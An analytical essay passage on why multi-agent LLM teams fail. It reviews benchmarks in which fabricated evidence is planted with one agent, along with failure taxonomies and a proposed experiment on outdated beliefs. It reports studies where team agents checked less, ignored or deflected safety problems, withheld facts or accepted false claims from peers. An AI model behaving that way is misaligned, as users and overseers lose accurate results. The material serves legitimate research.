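Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, built a benchmark called OffQuery to measure this gap. It has 1,310 medical cases and 93 disaster reports. The researchers split each record among several agents, so that one might have a patient's symptoms and another the laboratory results, and gave all of them a short shared summary. They then had GPT-4o invent plausible evidence for a wrong answer, gave some of it to one agent, and added more to the summary. The complete record refutes the invented evidence, but no single agent has that record.

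OffQuery scores three things separately:

- **Finding the unreliable source.** Which agent has the invented evidence?
- **Rebuilding the shared facts.** Does the team's final account keep the true facts and leave out the invented ones?
- **Answering the question.** Does the team choose the right one of four options?

These are the averages over seven models and three settings (two sets of medical cases and the disaster reports):

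| Condition | Finding the source | Rebuilding the facts | Answering the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 14.3% | 43.1% | 64.7% |
| ReGround, the researchers' repair method | 58.1% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Model with the complete, reliable record | 74.6% | 87.9% | 87.3% |

The gap can be much wider than the average. In one medical setting, GPT-5 teams answered 86.2% of questions correctly but scored 33.2% on rebuilding the facts and 10.9% on finding the source. A typical medical case has seven or eight agents, so guessing would find the source about 13% of the time. Discussion therefore gave these teams no advantage in finding the source.

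A team can lose points on the middle score by dropping true facts as well as by keeping false ones. Splitting the medical records among GPT-4o agents, without adding any false information, still lowered the score for rebuilding the facts from 88% to 58%. Answer scores fell less, from 94% to 88% in one medical setting and from 91% to 80% in the other.

A team whose account contains false facts can still answer correctly if the question doesn't depend on them. Wan and colleagues looked for the invented facts in the explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave for their medical answers. The facts appeared in 61% of GPT-4o's explanations for wrong answers and 14% of those for right answers. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 72% and 19%. This pattern would be expected if the models mostly reached correct answers without using the false facts, although a written explanation may not reflect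 what produced the answer.

The researchers then took 100 medical cases that the team had answered correctly despite having false information in its account. They asked for a broader plan covering the diagnosis, the main alternatives, immediate treatment and next steps. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one written from the reliable record. Two plans written from the same record would also sometimes disagree, so the false information may not explain all 43 inconsistencies. A test that scored only the first answer would have counted all of these cases as successes.

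OffQuery's results show that scoring can miss false facts, and it would miss outdated beliefs just as easily. But OffQuery's false facts were planted and had never been true, so the results don't show how often agents have outdated beliefs. Wan and colleagues leave facts that change over time to future work.

### A repair that depends on agreement

ReGround tries to settle what is true before the team relies on it:

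1. It compares the agents' private evidence without showing them the shared summary. When two agents conflict, the others offer evidence for or against each, and the one with less support joins a list of suspects.
2. It checks each suspect against evidence from agents that are not on the list, and picks out the least reliable.
3. It breaks the summary into single facts and keeps only those that the trusted agents' evidence supports.
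4. It answers the question from the resulting account.

This improved all three scores for every model in every setting. The method suits fabricated beliefs that one agent holds and the others can refute, but it could go wrong with outdated ones. Suppose four agents read the shop's threshold before the change and a fifth reads it afterwards. The four agree on 100, so ReGround would probably treat the fifth agent's figure as suspect, even though it is the only current one. Agreement among agents doesn't show which of two accurate readings is later, so the method would also need the time of each reading.

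### What MAST counted

Task scores may hide outdated beliefs, but researchers can also read through failed runs and classify what went wrong. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), experts studied 150 traces, which are full logs of a team's run, and developed a list of 14 failure types called MAST. Experts who labelled the same traces independently agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then helped extend the data to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

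High agreement means that people apply the labels consistently, but the labels may still not identify causes. Others have since used MAST's figures as evidence for particular causes. Yang and colleagues, who argue for concurrency control, cite 36.9% for "inter-agent misalignment" and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. *ToMAS* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark, describes the same category as failures to track other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.

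The 36.9% comes from an earlier version of the study with 210 traces. Over all 1,642 traces, the category accounts for 32.3% of the failures. It contains six types, and most of them have no necessary connection with outdated information:

| Type | Share of all failures | Could outdated information be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | 13.2% | Not by definition, since the mismatch can occur with perfectly current information |
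| The team drifts from its task | 7.4% | Not by definition |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Occasionally, but the type mainly covers unclear or incomplete information |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.2% | Yes, if an agent goes back to an earlier view of the work |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | Yes, if the input reported a change |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% | Yes, if the information concerned a change |

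The largest category of failures can occur with only one agent. It resembles correcting a belief and then failing to act on the correction, but when an agent reasons correctly and acts wrongly, an outdated belief isn't the cause.

The failure type closest to an outdated belief, "loss of conversation history" (2.8%), is in another category, system design. It occurs when an agent loses recent messages and falls back on an earlier state of the conversation. Together with the last three types in the table, it makes up just under 8% of failures, but many of those cases will not involve outdated information. For example, an agent can withhold a fact that never changed, such as which kind of username a service requires.

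The true figure could be higher than that 8%. "Step repetition", the most common type at 15.7%, could include agents that repeated a step because they didn't know another agent had finished it. An auditor would record the repetition but might not establish what the agent believed.

Agents in MAST's systems may also have had relatively few chances to end up with outdated beliefs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents with private information, points out that the teams in MAST shared a workspace and a program that directed them. Agents working on separate copies of a workspace might have outdated beliefs more often. In CooperBench, researchers attributed 42% of 50 failed runs to wrong expectations about a partner's work, but not all of those expectations were outdated either.

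The often-quoted range for MAST's overall failure rates, 41% to 86.7%, comes from benchmark tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite it as the failure rate of multi-agent systems in production, which the MAST study didn't measure.

### Failures with data that never changed

Yang and colleagues also rely on the benchmark in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It divides the input to a computing problem among 2 to 100 agents, which must exchange messages or files until every agent has the answer to the whole problem. For example, each agent may have a few numbers, and the team has to find the largest of them all. The input stays the same throughout a run.

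The researchers classified the outcomes of about 300 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all classified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 153 | 50.8% |
| An agent submitted before hearing from enough others | 112 | 37.2% |
| The agents submitted different answers | 90 | 29.9% |
| An agent had all the data but calculated wrongly | 86 | 28.6% |

Yang and colleagues add the second and third shares and report that missing synchronisation and conflicting states account for 67.1% of failures. But these are shares of all runs, including successful ones, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. Of the 301 runs, 135 (45%) had at least one of the problems. Among failed runs alone, the share is between 61% and 91%, depending on how many early submissions were correct.

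These problems are common, but they are mostly not outdated beliefs. One agent submitted 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Its information was incomplete but still current. Another run ended with 619 instead of 620 because of an addition error. An outdated message could sometimes lead agents to different answers, for instance if one agent kept another agent's provisional total after it had been corrected. The classification doesn't separate such cases from ordinary errors.

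A rule that makes agents wait until everyone has reported would prevent the early submissions, so they support part of the argument for concurrency control. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that teams whose agents have separate inputs may have other bottlenecks, and Silo-Bench gives every agent a separate input.

They also cite its measure of coordination cost:

cost = 1 − (success rate of the team) / (success rate of one agent with all the data)

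With gpt-oss-120b, no agent in any 50-agent team got the right answer on the hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues describe this as the result at "high contention", but the experiment varied the number of agents and task difficulty, not how often agents competed to change the same thing.

### Other explanations for the same failures

An agent may act without a relevant fact because nobody shared it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City. Only one knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and only one of the others knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The facts all four know favour a wrong choice, so the agents must share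 the facts that only one of them knows.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Further tests with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks suggest that agents could use the facts once they had them, but didn't share the ones they held. Teams scored 23.3% after an ordinary discussion, 46.7% when the prompt told them to share everything, and 96.7% when every agent had to reveal all its facts in the first round. Having an extra agent summarise the discussion didn't help (10%), so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

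In a log, an agent's failure to share information can look much like an outdated belief. If the dam releases its water and the agent that knows doesn't tell the others, they will go on believing that the bridge is usable. Their belief is now outdated, but the remedy is to get the agent to share what it knows, just as it would be if the fact had never changed.

Agents can also make mistakes by accepting what other agents tell them. In *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), agents worked on problems in networks where each could talk only to its neighbours. In one task, they had to sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same group. The agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including wrong assumptions about the shape of the network, though some noticed conflicts between their neighbours' choices and helped to resolve them. Other teams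 failed because they agreed on a strategy too late, or because agents followed a strategy without telling anyone.

The timing in this benchmark could also produce outdated beliefs. All agents write their messages at once and read them in the next round. If two neighbours are both in the red group, each may move to blue believing the other will stay in red, so they conflict again. The main score counts only whether the whole network succeeds, so a failure caused this way looks the same as one caused by an agent believing a false claim.

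A third possibility is that nobody checks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to act. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. The study was about safety, but less checking would also leave more outdated beliefs uncorrected. An auditor might then blame a failure on outdated information when the team would have missed an error in current information just as easily.

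### Varying only the freshness of information

To separate these causes, researchers could give the same model the same task and change only what it knows. In the shop, one agent would lower the threshold from 100 to 50 in every run, and another would then decide whether an order of 60 ships free. The instructions, tools and number of steps would stay the same:

| Version | What the deciding agent has | What extra failures would measure |
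|---|---|---|
| Fresh | A reading of 50, taken just after the change | Nothing, as this is the baseline |
| Outdated | A reading of 100, taken just before the change | The effect of outdated information |
| Missing | No reading, although the other agent knows the threshold | The effect of information that nobody shared |
| False | A colleague's claim that the threshold is 80, which it never was | The effect of accepting a false claim |

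The important comparison is between the first two rows, because if the team fails as often with a fresh reading as with an outdated one, the age of the information isn't the problem. Orders of 30 and 120 would be a further control, because the change doesn't affect them.

Researchers could also run every version with and without an agent in charge of checking. If that agent reduced failures equally in all versions, including the fresh one, the team's problem would be a general lack of checking. A much larger reduction in the outdated version would suggest that the agent was catching old information in particular.

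Earlier experiments include parts of this design. The moving-balloon test varied only the age of an observation, but it used a single agent. HiddenBench varied which agent had which facts, but the facts never changed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising a team while keeping the model, tools and prompt the same, because researchers in many studies give one team more information than another and then credit its better results to coordination. The same mistake is possible here if the agents with fresh information also get an extra reading or a longer context. Their study also shows the need for a large sample. With 100 forecasting questions, no difference between any two teams remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

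An experiment like this measures how much harm an outdated belief does when it occurs. To estimate how many real failures such beliefs cause, researchers also need to know how often they occur. Let p be the share of tasks in which an agent relies on outdated information, and let f₁ and f₀ be the failure rates for those same tasks with outdated and fresh information. If other tasks also fail at the rate f₀, then

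share of failures caused = p(f₁ − f₀) / [p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₀].

Suppose agents rely on outdated information in 10% of tasks and fail 70% of those. With current information, they would fail 20% of those tasks, the same rate as on the other tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, 250 fail, and 70 of the failures involve an outdated belief. An auditor who counted all 70 would attribute 28% of failures to outdated beliefs. But 20 of those 70 tasks would have failed anyway, so outdated beliefs caused only 50 failures, or 20% of the total.

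Auditors could use real logs to test whether an outdated belief contributed to a failure, if the software saved each version of the shared state. For each failed run, they would compare the values the agent used with the true values at that moment. If a value was outdated, they would restart the run from that point several times, half with the old value and half with the current one. More successes with the current value would be evidence that the outdated belief contributed.
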